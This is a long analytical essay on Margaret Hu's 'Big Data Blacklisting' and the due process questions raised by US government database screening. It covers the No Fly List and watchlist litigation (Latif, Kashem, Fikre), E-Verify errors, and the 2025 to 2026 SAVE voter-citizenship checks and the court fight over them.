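# Margaret Hu's "Big Data Blacklisting" and due process for people flagged by government databases

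## What the article claims, and the law it relies on

In the United States, officials and many employers check people's details against government records before letting them board a plane, start a job or stay on a voter roll. This is called database screening. In *Big Data Blacklisting*, the legal scholar Margaret Hu (2015) gave that name to the government's treatment of someone as "guilty until proven innocent" because of suspicious data or a database screening result.

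Hu argues that the flag itself takes away liberty, and that a missed flight or a lost job is "ancillary to the primary deprivation". If courts agreed, a plaintiff would first have to show that the government had blacklisted them, and it would matter less which freedom they had lost as a result. Hu puts this forward as a question for courts to consider, and she grants that they do not yet seem to recognise such a claim. She also finds the existing procedures for clearing one's name inadequate, but argues that better appeals may not be enough.

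Hu was an assistant professor at Washington and Lee University School of Law when she wrote the article. William & Mary Law School, where she now teaches, lists her as Davison Douglas Professor of Law and director of its Digital Democracy Lab, and as a former special policy counsel in the Civil Rights Division of the US Justice Department. She chose the word "blacklist" to recall the 1950s, when people lost their livelihoods on suspicion of communist sympathies. Other legal scholars had already compared terrorist watchlists with the lists of that period, and Hu extended the comparison to systems unrelated to terrorism.

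Hu bases her argument on five programmes. The terrorist watchlist, or Terrorist Screening Database (TSDB), is the federal government's consolidated file of known and suspected terrorists. The No Fly List is the small part of that file used to bar people from flying. Hu uses "No Work List" for E-Verify, the federal system employers use to check whether a new hire may legally work. Her "No Vote List" is the screening of voter rolls and registrations against government records, including SAVE, a federal system for checking immigration status and citizenship that was originally built for benefits offices. Her "No Citizenship List" is Secure Communities, a programme that checks the fingerprints of people under arrest against immigration databases. The Department of Homeland Security renamed it the Priority Enforcement Program in 2014.

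### Fair procedure and good enough reasons

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the federal government from depriving anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and the Fourteenth Amendment places the same limit on the states. Courts read two separate guarantees into those words, and an invented case shows how much they differ.

Suppose an airline refuses Walter Penn a boarding pass because his name and birth date resemble an entry on a watchlist, though he has done nothing wrong. If he sues under procedural due process, he is challenging how the government handled his case. It did not tell him that he was listed or why, and it gave him no chance to answer. Suppose he wins, and the government gives him its reasons and a fair hearing before a neutral official. If the official rules against him, procedural due process offers him no further remedy.

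Under substantive due process, Penn would instead argue that a database entry does not give the government sufficient reason to ground him, however fair the hearing. How strong the reason must be depends on the liberty at stake. If a court considers the liberty fundamental, which usually means "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition", the government faces strict scrutiny and must show that the measure is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. For any other liberty, the measure needs only a rational link to a legitimate purpose, a test governments rarely fail.

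Hu's thesis goes further than both claims. On her view, Penn seems to have lost something already, even if he never buys a ticket, because the government has put him among the people who must clear themselves before they can count on their ordinary freedoms. On the usual view, nothing has happened to him yet.

The amount of procedure that Penn could demand depends on a balancing test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case about disability benefits. Eldridge had first received his benefits in 1968, and the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether the government owed him an evidentiary hearing before it stopped paying. It decided that the government did not. Due process is "flexible", the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned, and what it requires turns on three factors:

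1. The private interest that the official action affects. For Penn, this is the ability to travel by air.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of additional safeguards. A match on name and birth date will catch some namesakes, and showing Penn the entry might clear the matter up in an afternoon.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and burden of the extra procedure. In a watchlist case the government will add the safety of passengers and the secrecy of its sources.

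The test covers how carefully the government must check, but not whether it should run the check at all. Hu cites the case only for the basic rule that people get notice and a hearing, and she does not apply the factors to any of her five programmes.

Before a court does any balancing, Penn has to show that he lost something the clause protects, called a "liberty interest". The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Paul v. Davis* (1976) is an obstacle for a person who has been flagged but hasn't missed a flight. In late 1972 two police chiefs in and around Louisville, Kentucky, sent about 800 merchants a five-page flyer of mug shots under the heading "Active Shoplifters". It included Edward Charles Davis III, a newspaper photographer. Police had arrested him for shoplifting the year before, he had pleaded not guilty, and no court had resolved the charge. A judge dismissed it shortly after the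 flyer went out. Davis kept his job, but his supervisor warned him that he "had best not find himself in a similar situation" again.

Davis said the flyer would make him afraid to enter shops and would hurt his chances of future work. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that this might be so but ruled against him. It held that reputation alone, "apart from some more tangible interests such as employment", was neither liberty nor property. Justice Rehnquist wrote for the majority that otherwise nearly every injury by a state official would become a constitutional case. Under the resulting rule, which lawyers call "stigma-plus", official damage to reputation triggers due process only when it comes with a further concrete loss.

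Scholars disliked the decision from the start. Mitnick, writing in the *UC Davis Law Review*, collects criticisms that include "wholly startling" and "one of the most peculiar opinions in due process jurisprudence". But the justices later reaffirmed the rule in *Siegert v. Gilley*, and it remains an obstacle for anyone who wants to sue over a flag alone.

Hu does not discuss *Paul v. Davis*, a surprising omission because its holding conflicts with her central claim. She says the label itself is the primary loss, but the majority in *Paul* held that stigma alone does not deprive a person of liberty or property. Although Davis's claim concerned procedural due process and hers concerns substantive due process, a court that does not count freedom from stigma as a liberty is unlikely to count it as a fundamental one.

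Hu could answer with a passage from Rehnquist's own opinion. He discussed a 1951 case about a real blacklist, the Attorney General's list of "Communist" organisations, and quoted Justice Douglas, who had distinguished "name calling by public officials" from "a determination of status". A database flag on which an airline or an employer will act looks much more like a determination of status. But Douglas was pointing to the consequences of the designation, including what regulatory agencies would do next, and Hu wants to make consequences secondary.

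### Small data and big data

Hu argues that courts should accept a new liberty interest now because the existing rights took shape in a "small data" world, and government has since moved into a "big data" one. Neither term has a settled definition. Small data roughly means limited, structured records that one institution controls and uses to answer a particular question. Big data usually means large amounts of varied information that arrives quickly, along with the tools for combining it and drawing inferences from it.

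Hu's argument depends on what small data and big data each allow a government to do. With small data, officials could generally obstruct people's freedoms only one at a time or in groups. Obstructing them en masse took physical force, as in mass internment, and the expense and visibility of force held governments back. The Louisville flyer is a small-data example, since it took two police forces to produce a printed list for the Christmas season that cast suspicion on only a few pages of people. A screening system can cast suspicion on millions without anyone leaving a desk. It can also require citizens to go through it before exercising a right they used to exercise directly, which Hu calls the "digital mediation" of rights.

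The contrast oversimplifies the history. Officials denied people passports and jobs from paper files long before they had databases, as Hu's own references to the McCarthy period show. The term "big data" also fits some of her cases only loosely. E-Verify compares a worker's details with government records, which is closer to looking someone up than to predicting what they will do. Hu replies that this kind of identity matching has changed in character now that it runs across large linked databases, and she notes that a 2014 White House report on big data included E-Verify. Her point about the shift in cost and scale is stronger, and it doesn't depend on what the technology is called.

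Hu lists ten features that make a programme suspect, several of which overlap. The largest group concerns that shift: enormous databases, unequal power between the state and the citizen, the falling cost of collecting data and acting on it, and the potential for anyone in a database to become a target. Her example is the removal of voters from the rolls, which costs almost nothing once a computer draws up the names.

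Many of these systems also aim to stop something before it happens, so they impose consequences on people who have committed no offence. Hu draws on the legal scholar David Cole, who points out that a state acting on predictions must accept less certainty than one punishing a past act.

Flagging also puts the burden of proof on the person flagged, who must show that the flag is wrong. Hu writes, "Without a presumption of innocence, there is no presumption of liberty." But the presumption of innocence is a rule of criminal trials, and applicants for a licence or a benefit have always had to prove eligibility. Her point is strongest when the person is not asking the government for anything special and only wants to do what everyone else does.

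Secrecy adds to that burden. People may get no meaningful notice of a flag's consequences, and they often cannot examine the evidence, databases or algorithm behind it. The harm is also hard to detect or repair. Someone may never learn that a screening result led to a refusal, and existing constitutional doctrine sets few limits on harm of this size. Because the result seems scientific and statistical, it can make a bad decision look well founded.

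Hu does not say how many of the ten features a programme must show, or how strongly. A tax office that matches wage reports against returns would show several of them, and few people would call it a blacklist. The list works better as a set of questions to ask about a programme than as a legal test.

Database screening can create a blacklist without anyone compiling a list of names. In the 1950s, somebody suspected a person and wrote down the name. Screening often starts instead with a piece of data, such as a Social Security number that does not fit the record, and the consequences fall on whoever is attached to it, even if nobody suspected that person of anything. Depending on the programme, the trigger may be a match, as when a voter's details turn up in an immigration file, or the absence of one, as when a worker's details are missing from a database where they should appear. The "No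 Work List", for example, consists of whoever the system fails to clear on a given day.

This describes the work, voting and immigration programmes well, but it fits the No Fly List and the terrorist watchlist less well, because those are lists of names and officials nominate people for them. Hu allows for this by saying that big data blacklisting may involve a list but does not need one.

### The limits Hu sets

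Hu covers only government programmes, because her argument is constitutional and the due process clauses restrain governments. Private credit scoring, for example, falls outside its scope. E-Verify is a less clear case because it depends on private employers to enter employees' details and act on the result, and Hu treats those employers as delegates of the government.

Hu admits to "an unavoidable degree of speculation" about the programmes that draw on classified information. The two terrorism lists are not technically classified, but much of the intelligence behind them is, and outsiders cannot see which data or methods put a given person on them. Her evidence is stronger for E-Verify, which government auditors and outside contractors had examined several times by 2015.

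Hu says big data tools have legitimate and valuable uses. She calls the article mainly descriptive. Because it covers five programmes together, it gives less factual and legal detail than a study of any one of them could, and she concedes that they use different databases and algorithms and offer different routes of appeal. She leaves the closer application of due process to each programme for later work, and calls for more empirical evidence on how unreliable the systems are and why.

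## The No Fly List and the terrorist watchlist

On September 10, 2001, the US government's list of people whom airlines had to refuse had sixteen names. By December it had almost 600, Hu writes, and officials had split it into the No Fly List and the Selectee List, which named people whom airlines had to pick out for extra screening, along with their luggage. Other agencies kept their own terrorism lists. In September 2003 President George W. Bush ordered the government to consolidate the lists, and the new Terrorist Screening Center, which the FBI runs, merged as many as twelve of them into the terrorist watchlist. The No Fly List and the Selectee List are both part of that watchlist.

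### How a person gets listed

A listing begins when an official thinks someone may be a terrorist. Fisher (2019) described the steps in *Kashem v. Barr*, a ruling for the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. A federal agency nominates the person and summarises its information. The Terrorist Screening Center then decides whether that information meets the standard for listing. Hu adds that its staff also check that they have enough detail to identify the person. The rules bar agencies from nominating someone solely because of race, religion or constitutionally protected speech, though the word "solely" leaves room for agencies to consider these alongside other reasons.

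The standard is "reasonable suspicion". The agency needs more than a hunch. It must have specific information that, with sensible inferences, justifies treating the person as a known or suspected terrorist. Judge Anna Brown of the US District Court for the District of Oregon pointed out in *Latif v. Holder* (2014) that this standard is low. Police need the same level of suspicion to stop somebody briefly on the street, and it is well below "more likely than not". The wording arguably lowers the standard further, because an agency needs only reasonable grounds for thinking that the person is *suspected* of terrorism.

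For the No Fly List, the Center must reasonably suspect that the person poses a threat of at least one of these:

- terrorism against aviation
- domestic terrorism against the US homeland
- international terrorism against US government facilities or personnel abroad
- a violent act of terrorism that the person is "operationally capable" of carrying out

The last of these need not involve an aircraft, and the government applied it to three of the four plaintiffs in *Kashem*. The government did not disclose the criteria until well after the lawsuit began in 2010.

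Hu describes this as a higher standard than the one for the wider watchlist. Officials must suspect something more specific, but they don't have to be any more certain of it. As the *Kashem* plaintiffs argued, the government can keep people off planes because they might be a threat, even if it has concluded that they probably aren't.

Matching matters more at the next stage, when the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses the list to screen passengers. Walter Penn, the invented traveller, was caught at this stage because his details resembled somebody else's entry. Hu's real examples of people who ran into trouble include a Marine on his way home from Iraq, a senator and a member of the House of Representatives.

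Hu also suggests that algorithms may help to single people out. The public court record offers little support for this. In *Latif* and *Kashem*, the judges described officials assessing information about a particular person. Some of that information may come from intercepted communications ("signals intelligence"), and software may have sifted it before an analyst read it. But neither court described a predictive score that put anyone on the list.

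According to the US District Court for the District of Oregon, a human error in November 2004 put Rahinah Ibrahim, who held a US student visa, on the No Fly List. The government soon took her off it, but revoked her visa in January 2005. It decided in 2006 that she had no link to terrorism, yet in 2009 officials again nominated her to the wider watchlist, under a secret exception to the reasonable suspicion standard. When she applied for a new visa that year, somebody wrote "Terrorist" by hand on the refusal letter. Nobody discovered the original mistake until 2013.

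### How many people are listed

Hu greatly overstates the size of the No Fly List. She writes that it had over 700,000 names according to a 2007 Justice Department report, and about 550,000 in 2012 according to the FBI. But one of her own footnotes cites a February 2012 CBS News story headlined "No-Fly List Doubles in a Year—Now 21,000 Names". Her source for the 550,000 figure appeared four months later, and the list can hardly have grown twenty-six-fold in that time.

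Both larger figures almost certainly describe the whole watchlist. The 700,000 figure comes from a news story whose headline refers to the "Terrorist Watch List", and the passage Hu quotes from it counts records, not people. One person can have several records. Hu also reports that the intelligence database that feeds the watchlist held about 740,000 people in December 2011. A No Fly List of 550,000 would have been three-quarters the size of that database, far too large for a list that is only a small part of the watchlist.

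According to FBI figures that Senator Dianne Feinstein published in 2016, about 81,000 people were on the No Fly List, fewer than 1,000 of them US citizens or permanent residents, and roughly a million were on the watchlist as a whole. CBS News reported in 2023 that the watchlist had grown to about two million.

The correction weakens Hu's argument about scale. She wants to show that the government casts suspicion on people en masse, and the watchlist may well do that to foreigners. But by her own figures, only about 500 American citizens are on the No Fly List and 5,000 on the watchlist. Being listed can seriously disrupt a person's life, but the other programmes she discusses screen far more people.

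Her evidence on accuracy is mostly old. A Justice Department audit of the Center's early work found that some people were wrongly included and others wrongly left out, and a later study classified 35% of the entries as outdated. The government told the US District Court for the District of Oregon that inspectors had found significant progress by 2009. The court accepted that the Center seemed to have improved, but thought Ibrahim's case showed that a serious error could still persist for nine years.

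### Trying to get off the list

Hu's appendix includes Raymond Knaeble, a US Army veteran. The US District Court for the District of Oregon gave a fuller account of his case, based on facts the government chose not to contest at that stage. In March 2010 he flew from Kuwait to Bogotá to marry a Colombian woman. On March 14 he tried to fly on to Miami, but the airline would not let him board. FBI agents questioned him repeatedly in Colombia. He lost an offer of a job in Qatar because he couldn't get home for the medical examination it required. He tried to return through Mexico, but officials there held him for more than 15 hours and made him go back to Bogotá. He reached the United States in August, after a twelve-day journey through Panama City and Mexicali during which officials of several countries detained and searched him.

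Five of the thirteen plaintiffs in *Latif* also said FBI agents had offered to help them fly home or get off the list if they would talk or act as informants. If that is right, the list gave agents leverage over people that had little to do with aircraft safety.

Like the other plaintiffs, Knaeble applied to DHS TRIP, the Department of Homeland Security's redress programme for travellers who believe they were wrongly flagged. At the time, the programme forwarded any complaint that matched a watchlist entry to the Terrorist Screening Center, which consulted the agency that had nominated the person and made a decision. The government then sent the traveller a letter saying that it had finished its review, but not whether he was on a list, why, or whether he could fly in future. If he went to court, the government could show the judge its evidence without showing it to him.

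This might have been enough for Penn, since officials could see that they had the wrong man and correct the record. But the government did mean to list Knaeble, and he had no idea what he was supposed to disprove.

After losing *Latif*, the government introduced a new process in 2015:

1. A traveller whom an airline has turned away applies to DHS TRIP. If the traveller is on the No Fly List, the programme says so.
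2. On request, it names the criterion that the traveller meets. It may add an unclassified summary of the reasons, depending on the security interests involved.
3. The traveller can reply in writing and send evidence.
4. The Terrorist Screening Center recommends an outcome, and the head of TSA makes the final decision.
5. The traveller can ask a federal appeals court to review it.

Hu, writing just after this change, criticized the new process. She noted that a traveller might get an incomplete summary or none at all, with no guaranteed access to the underlying evidence and no live hearing at which to question witnesses. The process also did not appear to let people find out whether they were on the Selectee List.

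### The case for secrecy, and two rulings on fairness

The government argues that secrecy protects its sources. A watchlist entry may rest on an informant, a foreign government or an intercepted call. If officials explain the entry, the listed person may work out who talked or how officials were listening, and the government can lose the source or put a life in danger. A live hearing is riskier than an exchange of letters, because a lawyer's question or a witness's answer can reveal a secret by accident. Even a lawyer with a security clearance is one more person who might leak. Reports often mix secret and non-secret facts, which makes them hard to separate. Officials must also weigh the risk of wrongly grounding a tourist against the far worse risk of failing to stop a bomber.

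Both courts accepted that these interests were compelling. Each then applied the *Mathews* balancing test.

| | *Latif* (2014), on the old process | *Kashem* (2019), on the new one |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller's interest | Very strong. The ban makes most international travel very difficult or impossible, and it marks people as suspected terrorists in front of airline staff and bystanders. | Substantial, but the freedom to travel abroad gives way to reasonable security rules. |
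| The risk of error, and the value of more safeguards | High. Officials need little evidence, and the record contains only their side. Notice and reasons would help a great deal. | Acceptable. These plaintiffs generally knew the reasons and could reply in writing. |
| The government's interest | Compelling, but officials can often summarise their reasons or show them to a cleared lawyer. | Compelling enough to justify withholding some reasons and evidence, and refusing a hearing. |
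| Result | Unconstitutional | Constitutional for these plaintiffs |

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because they concern different procedures. Judge Brown, who had struck down the old process, ruled for the government on the new one in 2016, after officials had privately shown her what they were withholding and why.

Fisher also held that listed travellers are presumptively entitled to all the reasons for their listing and to the unclassified evidence itself, though the government's new process had offered only summaries. Officials may withhold classified material only if it truly bears on national security and no partial alternative is possible, such as providing a summary or disclosing the material to a lawyer with a security clearance. He said judges should examine such claims critically, and he allowed that some future No Fly case might require a live hearing.

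Knaeble and the other three remaining plaintiffs still lost. Fisher decided that the government had good reason to withhold what it did, or that any error would not have changed the outcome. The government had made fairly detailed allegations against three of the men, saying that two had trained with militants in Somalia and that the third had supported the cleric Anwar al-Aulaqi and advocated bombings. Fisher did not match the allegations to names, and he stressed that the men disputed the government's conclusions, which no court had tested. None of the four had been charged with a crime, but none had sent evidence with his written reply.

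The government told the fourth man, in a single sentence, that it had "concerns about the nature and purpose" of his trip to Yemen in 2010. After reading the secret file, Fisher concluded that officials could not safely have told him more. Fisher may have been right, but the man had to answer an accusation he could only guess at, and nobody outside the court and the government can check the judges' conclusion.

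The reasoning on the standard of proof is weaker. The plaintiffs wanted "clear and convincing evidence", which the government must produce before it deports someone or commits them to a psychiatric hospital. Fisher noted that those are graver losses than a flying ban, but also that courts had accepted reasonable suspicion only for lesser intrusions such as a street stop, whereas a No Fly listing has no end date. He upheld the reasonable suspicion standard because Congress had told TSA to look for passengers who "may be" a threat. But what Congress wanted is only weak evidence of what the Constitution allows.

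### Predicting who is dangerous

Besides the secrecy, the plaintiffs objected that the government was punishing them for what it predicted they might do. They submitted statements from James Austin, a sociologist who specialises in risk assessment in criminal justice, and Marc Sageman, a forensic psychiatrist and consultant to the intelligence community. Neither knew of any method that could reliably predict terrorist activity.

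Rare events are hard to predict even with a good test. Suppose one traveller in a million is planning an attack, and a test always catches that traveller but wrongly flags one innocent traveller in a thousand. The test will flag about a thousand innocent people for every attacker. The government would reply that it doesn't test everyone, but nominates people to the watchlist because of specific information about them. This helps, but how much depends on the quality of that information, which the traveller may not be able to see.

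The plaintiffs used the point mainly to argue that the No Fly criteria were too vague, since nobody could tell what behaviour would lead to a listing. Fisher answered with two Supreme Court cases. The Court had let judges detain juveniles before trial if there was a "serious risk" that they would offend (*Schall v. Martin*), and had let juries consider a murderer's future dangerousness when deciding on a death sentence (*Jurek v. Texas*). Fisher reasoned that if those predictions were not too vague, the No Fly criteria were not too vague either. He added that anyone who did what these four men had allegedly done could have expected suspicion.

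The plaintiffs argued that these cases were different. In *Schall* a judge had to find probable cause that the juvenile had already committed a crime, and in *Jurek* a jury had already convicted the defendant. Both had lawyers, saw the evidence and got a hearing. Courts also had decades of experience with such predictions, and nobody had shown that officials could predict terrorism. Fisher replied that these concerns had more to do with due process than with vagueness. But in his procedural due process analysis, he mentioned the two experts only in a footnote and did not weigh what they said. He never reached the substantive claims. The Ninth Circuit therefore upheld the list without deciding whether anyone can predict terrorism well enough to justify barring a person from flying indefinitely.

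### The claims that courts have not settled

The substantive claims in *Kashem* failed because the plaintiffs were in the wrong court. A federal statute sends challenges to TSA orders to the appeals courts. Under the old process, the Terrorist Screening Center made the final decision, so a trial court could hear the case. The 2015 reform gave the final decision to the head of TSA, and as a side effect, trial judges could no longer hear these claims. Fisher left the men free to start again in an appeals court, but admitted that trial courts are better equipped to establish facts. These claims were the closest in the case to Hu's theory, and the court did not rule on their merits.

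*Elhady v. Kable* came closer to testing Hu's idea that a flag is itself a loss of liberty. A group of US citizens challenged the wider watchlist, complaining of searches, questioning and long delays at airports and borders. A federal judge in Virginia ruled in 2019 that the government had denied them due process, but the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed that decision in 2021. It held that delays and inconvenience of this kind did not take away the freedom to travel. It also rejected their reputation claim, partly because the government does not publish the watchlist. Hu counts secrecy among the harms of blacklisting, but here it helped to defeat the claim.

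In *Latif*, the US District Court for the District of Oregon accepted a stigma-plus claim that depended heavily on the flying ban. The plaintiffs were stigmatized at the airport, and they could also no longer legally fly. Even then, the court thought the harm to their reputations was fairly limited, since only airline staff and people near the counter would have seen what happened. Someone who is on the watchlist but can still board a plane has a much harder case to make.

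The Supreme Court considered the No Fly List in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), but only to decide whether a lawsuit could continue. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, said that during a trip to Sudan, FBI agents had told him he was on the list and had offered to help remove him if he became an informant. He sued, and in 2016 the government took him off the list. It later declared that it would not put him back on the basis of "currently available information", and argued that the case was over. The justices unanimously disagreed, because the declaration did not rule out listing him again if he did the same things in future. The government can therefore no longer count on ending a case by removing the plaintiff's name, though the justices did not say whether it had been entitled to list Fikre.

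## Screening for work, voting and immigration status

E-Verify, the voter checks and Secure Communities differ from the No Fly List in that they screen a whole group, such as a company's new hires or everyone a police force arrests, and flag the people whose records raise a question. Many of their mistakes come from outdated or mistyped records.

### E-Verify and the "No Work List"

Jessica St. Pierre, a US citizen in Florida, lost her job at a telecommunications company after E-Verify failed to match her details. Hu lists her in an appendix of citizens who say they lost work because of the system.

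A company that uses E-Verify enters a new employee's name, date of birth, Social Security number and other identity details online. The system compares them with the Social Security Administration's records and with immigration databases at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and usually returns a result within seconds. If the details don't match, the company receives a tentative nonconfirmation, which the worker must contest or risk dismissal.

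The employer has to tell the worker and allow a challenge. The worker has eight federal working days to contact the right agency, and officials have about two more to check the records by hand, though they can extend a case. If the worker does nothing, or officials still can't confirm the details, the employer may dismiss the worker. Hu reports no formal appeal against a final result, whereas people on the No Fly List can at least ask a federal appeals court to review theirs.

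St. Pierre could not clear the mismatch, and the company dismissed her. She spent three months out of work and then took a job at much lower pay. With help from the National Immigration Law Center, she later learned that the apparent cause was two spaces her employer had typed after her surname. The process is designed for problems that a worker can fix by going to a government office, but the government's record of her was probably correct all along.

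Many workers never contest an E-Verify mismatch because they don't know about it. Westat, a research firm that evaluated E-Verify for DHS, found in 2009 that 98% of employers said they always told workers about a mismatch. Only 58% of the affected workers remembered being told, and only 28% of their files contained a signed notice. Some employers also broke the rules by secretly running applicants through the system before hiring them, and an applicant who gets no offer has little reason to suspect that a database was involved. DHS has since set up a unit to monitor employers, a website where people can check their own records, and email notices for workers who provide an address.

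By a rough estimate from Hu's figures, about 121,000 lawful workers got a mismatch in 2012, or one for every 175 queries. This assumes that 2.6% of the roughly 21.2 million queries employers ran that year produced tentative nonconfirmations, about 551,000 in all, and that 22% of those went to lawful workers. The estimate is rough because both percentages come from earlier years.

Hu also gives a "shocking" rival estimate, which she attributes only to "another study", that 95% of tentative nonconfirmations were wrong. Her footnotes for this figure and the 22% estimate cite the same page of a 2011 Migration Policy Institute report by Marc Rosenblum, and she does not say which workers or employers the 95% covers. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with her evidence that workers contested only about 15% of tentative nonconfirmations. If 95% were wrong, more than four in five of the lawful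 workers affected must not have contested them. Poor notice makes that conceivable, but the 22% estimate is safer.

Her largest figure for lost jobs is even weaker. Hu writes that employers may have denied work to "up to 189,000" citizens and other authorised workers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had counted about 189,000 new hires in fiscal year 2009 who received a final nonconfirmation because their status "remained unresolved". Some were probably lawful workers who never heard about the mismatch or gave up. Others had no right to work, so they had no reason to contest the mismatch. The GAO's figure doesn't separate the two groups.

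The evidence that errors fall unevenly is much stronger. Counting only the wrong results that people contested and cleared, the error rate was about 0.1% for citizens born in the United States and 3.2% for citizens born abroad, a thirty-two-fold difference. Hu gives a ninety-eight-fold difference for naturalised citizens, from an older evaluation. Foreign names are more often transposed, and agencies do not always learn that somebody has become a citizen. Juan Carlos Ochoa, who worked at a car dealership in Arizona, had been a citizen since 2000, but apparently nobody had told the Social Security Administration. His employer fired him, he could not pay his electricity bill, and he allegedly spent over $400 on a new naturalisation certificate to clear his name.

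E-Verify seems to have become more accurate. The Washington Times (2026) reports that, by the government's figures, it wrongly flags fewer than 2 in 1,000 applicants. At the 2012 volume, that would be at most about 42,000 people a year, roughly a third of the earlier estimate. But if officials count only workers who successfully contest a mismatch, the figures leave out those who were wrongly flagged but gave up or never knew about the mismatch.

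Federal law leaves E-Verify voluntary for most private employers. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Whiting* (2011), however, the Supreme Court upheld an Arizona law requiring every employer in the state to use it, and several other states have similar laws. Where every employer must use the system, a worker with an erroneous record can't avoid the check by applying elsewhere in the state.

### Voter rolls before 2025

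Hu's "No Vote List" covers two kinds of check. The first comes from the Help America Vote Act of 2002, which requires states to compare a new voter registration applicant's details with driving licence records or, using the last four digits of the Social Security number, with Social Security records. Applicants are flagged when their details don't match. The law does not specify how officials should compare the records or act on the result, so the consequences of a misspelling depend on the state.

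Florida and Colorado searched driving licence records for people who had been noncitizens when they got their licences, then compared those names with their voter rolls. They treated a match as a warning sign and used SAVE to check whether the person had since become a citizen.

The first step was bound to flag naturalised citizens. Someone may get a licence as a permanent resident, then become a citizen and register to vote while the licence file still lists them as a foreigner. The SAVE check should clear them, but only if the immigration records are current.

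Hu links the states' interest in SAVE to *Shelby County v. Holder*, in which the Supreme Court struck down the formula for determining which states needed federal approval to change their voting rules. She writes that thirteen states petitioned for access in July 2012, one month after the ruling. But the Court decided *Shelby County* in June 2013, so the ruling cannot have prompted the petition.

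Her appendix also offers little evidence against SAVE, since she does not trace any of the three voter purges it describes to SAVE or to the Help America Vote Act. Virginia tried to remove nearly 40,000 voters who appeared to be registered in another state too. A Mississippi election commissioner used her home computer to remove more than 10,000 voters, including a Republican candidate for Congress. In Muscogee County, Georgia, a program compared voters with convicted felons by name alone, and over a third of the 700 people it flagged called to say the county had made a mistake. The Georgia purge is a good example of careless matching, but it did not involve citizenship.

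### SAVE since the 2025 overhaul

When Hu wrote, five states and five Arizona counties had agreements to check their voter rolls with SAVE. They could check only one person at a time and needed that person's immigration number, which states often don't have and which people born in the United States never receive. In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to make citizenship checks easier for election officials, and by May DHS was letting states search by Social Security number and upload their whole voter roll at once.

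The Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026) describes the new search:

1. An official uploads names, dates of birth and full or partial Social Security numbers.
2. SAVE looks for each person in Social Security records, and checks whether those records show a living citizen.
3. If they don't, and an immigration number is available, SAVE searches sixteen more federal systems.
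4. If that fails too, an analyst searches by hand, using paper files if necessary.
5. If the analyst cannot confirm citizenship, SAVE prompts the state to ask the voter for proof or to supply more information for the search.

The second step is the weak point. Social Security records can be out of date for naturalised citizens because the agency has historically relied on them to come in and report the change, according to PolitiFact. The later steps should catch this, but SAVE could not search DHS files without an immigration number, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *What Is the SAVE System?*, which draws on official records from December 2025. The Center has supported a legal challenge to the overhaul, but the wider search also depends on that number according to the government's own description.

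By September 2026, the government had used the system to check more than 65 million voters in 26 states and had flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, or about one in 2,270, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). Few of the people flagged seem to have voted illegally. Louisiana found 79 likely noncitizens who had voted in elections going back to the 1980s, and Tennessee referred 42 people to the FBI, according to NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025).

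Some of those flagged were citizens. Texas submitted all 18 million of its voters to SAVE, which flagged 2,724. Reporters for ProPublica and The Texas Tribune found at least 87 mistakes across 29 counties. In Duval County, all three flagged voters were citizens. The state had told county officials to demand proof of citizenship and to remove anyone who did not reply. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) describes a broader examination in which 22% of those flagged were citizens. Some of the other 78% may also have been citizens who did not answer.

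If the 22% rate held everywhere, SAVE would have wrongly flagged about 6,300 citizens. That is one in 10,000 of the voters checked, so the system looks very accurate overall. But it would be wrong about more than one in five of the flagged names on an election clerk's list, and terrorists were hard to predict for the same reason.

SAVE also looks for voters who have died, and those flags are far more common. PBS's *Critics fear a midterm purge* reports 384,000 potentially dead voters among about 67 million registrations. Dallas officials cancelled the registration of Domingo Garcia, a 68-year-old lawyer who had voted regularly for 50 years. They gave no explanation, and he suspects they thought he was dead.

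The government has a reasonable case for the overhaul. Federal law requires states to keep their rolls accurate, and five states had sued because the old system could not answer most of their queries. The Department of Justice also argues that SAVE disqualifies nobody, because the states decide whom to remove, and that it never reports that a person is not a citizen, only that it could not confirm citizenship. As the Brennan Center points out, election offices sign agreements that require them to let voters prove their citizenship. Most voters with a passport could do so easily.

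But a voter who overlooks the letter may lose their registration, and not everybody has the required papers. Hu cites a 2006 survey estimating that 13 million citizens could not readily produce a passport, birth certificate or naturalisation papers. The Justice Department distinguishes between "not a citizen" and "not confirmed", but that distinction matters less to a voter whose county removes people who don't reply.

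### The court fight over SAVE

The League of Women Voters and other groups sued in September 2025. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set the new system aside on June 22, 2026. In a later opinion, *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), she described it as an unlawful "centralized federal database" of citizens' private information. She based the ruling on the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the statute governing how agencies make decisions. She did not decide whether SAVE violated due process.

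The government switched the new features off. In July a federal judge in Florida ordered it to restore some of them for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio, because DHS had promised them in a settlement. The Texas Tribune reported in August that Texas no longer had access but could keep investigating the voters SAVE had already flagged.

On September 25 the Supreme Court let the whole system resume while the appeal continues. In *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the majority relied on a 1996 statute that bars officials from restricting the exchange of citizenship information with the immigration authorities, "notwithstanding" any other law. The majority thought this probably overrode the privacy statutes and so expected the government to win, but the government could still lose the appeal. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, writing for the three dissenters, objected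 that the majority had not considered the harm to recently naturalised citizens, who might lose their registration or have to prove their citizenship before voting.

The ruling came less than six weeks before the November elections. Federal law bars states from removing voters "systematically" in the 90 days before a federal election, though the majority noted that inquiries into individual voters were still allowed. Administration officials and Republican state officials have argued that the ban should not protect noncitizens who were never entitled to register.

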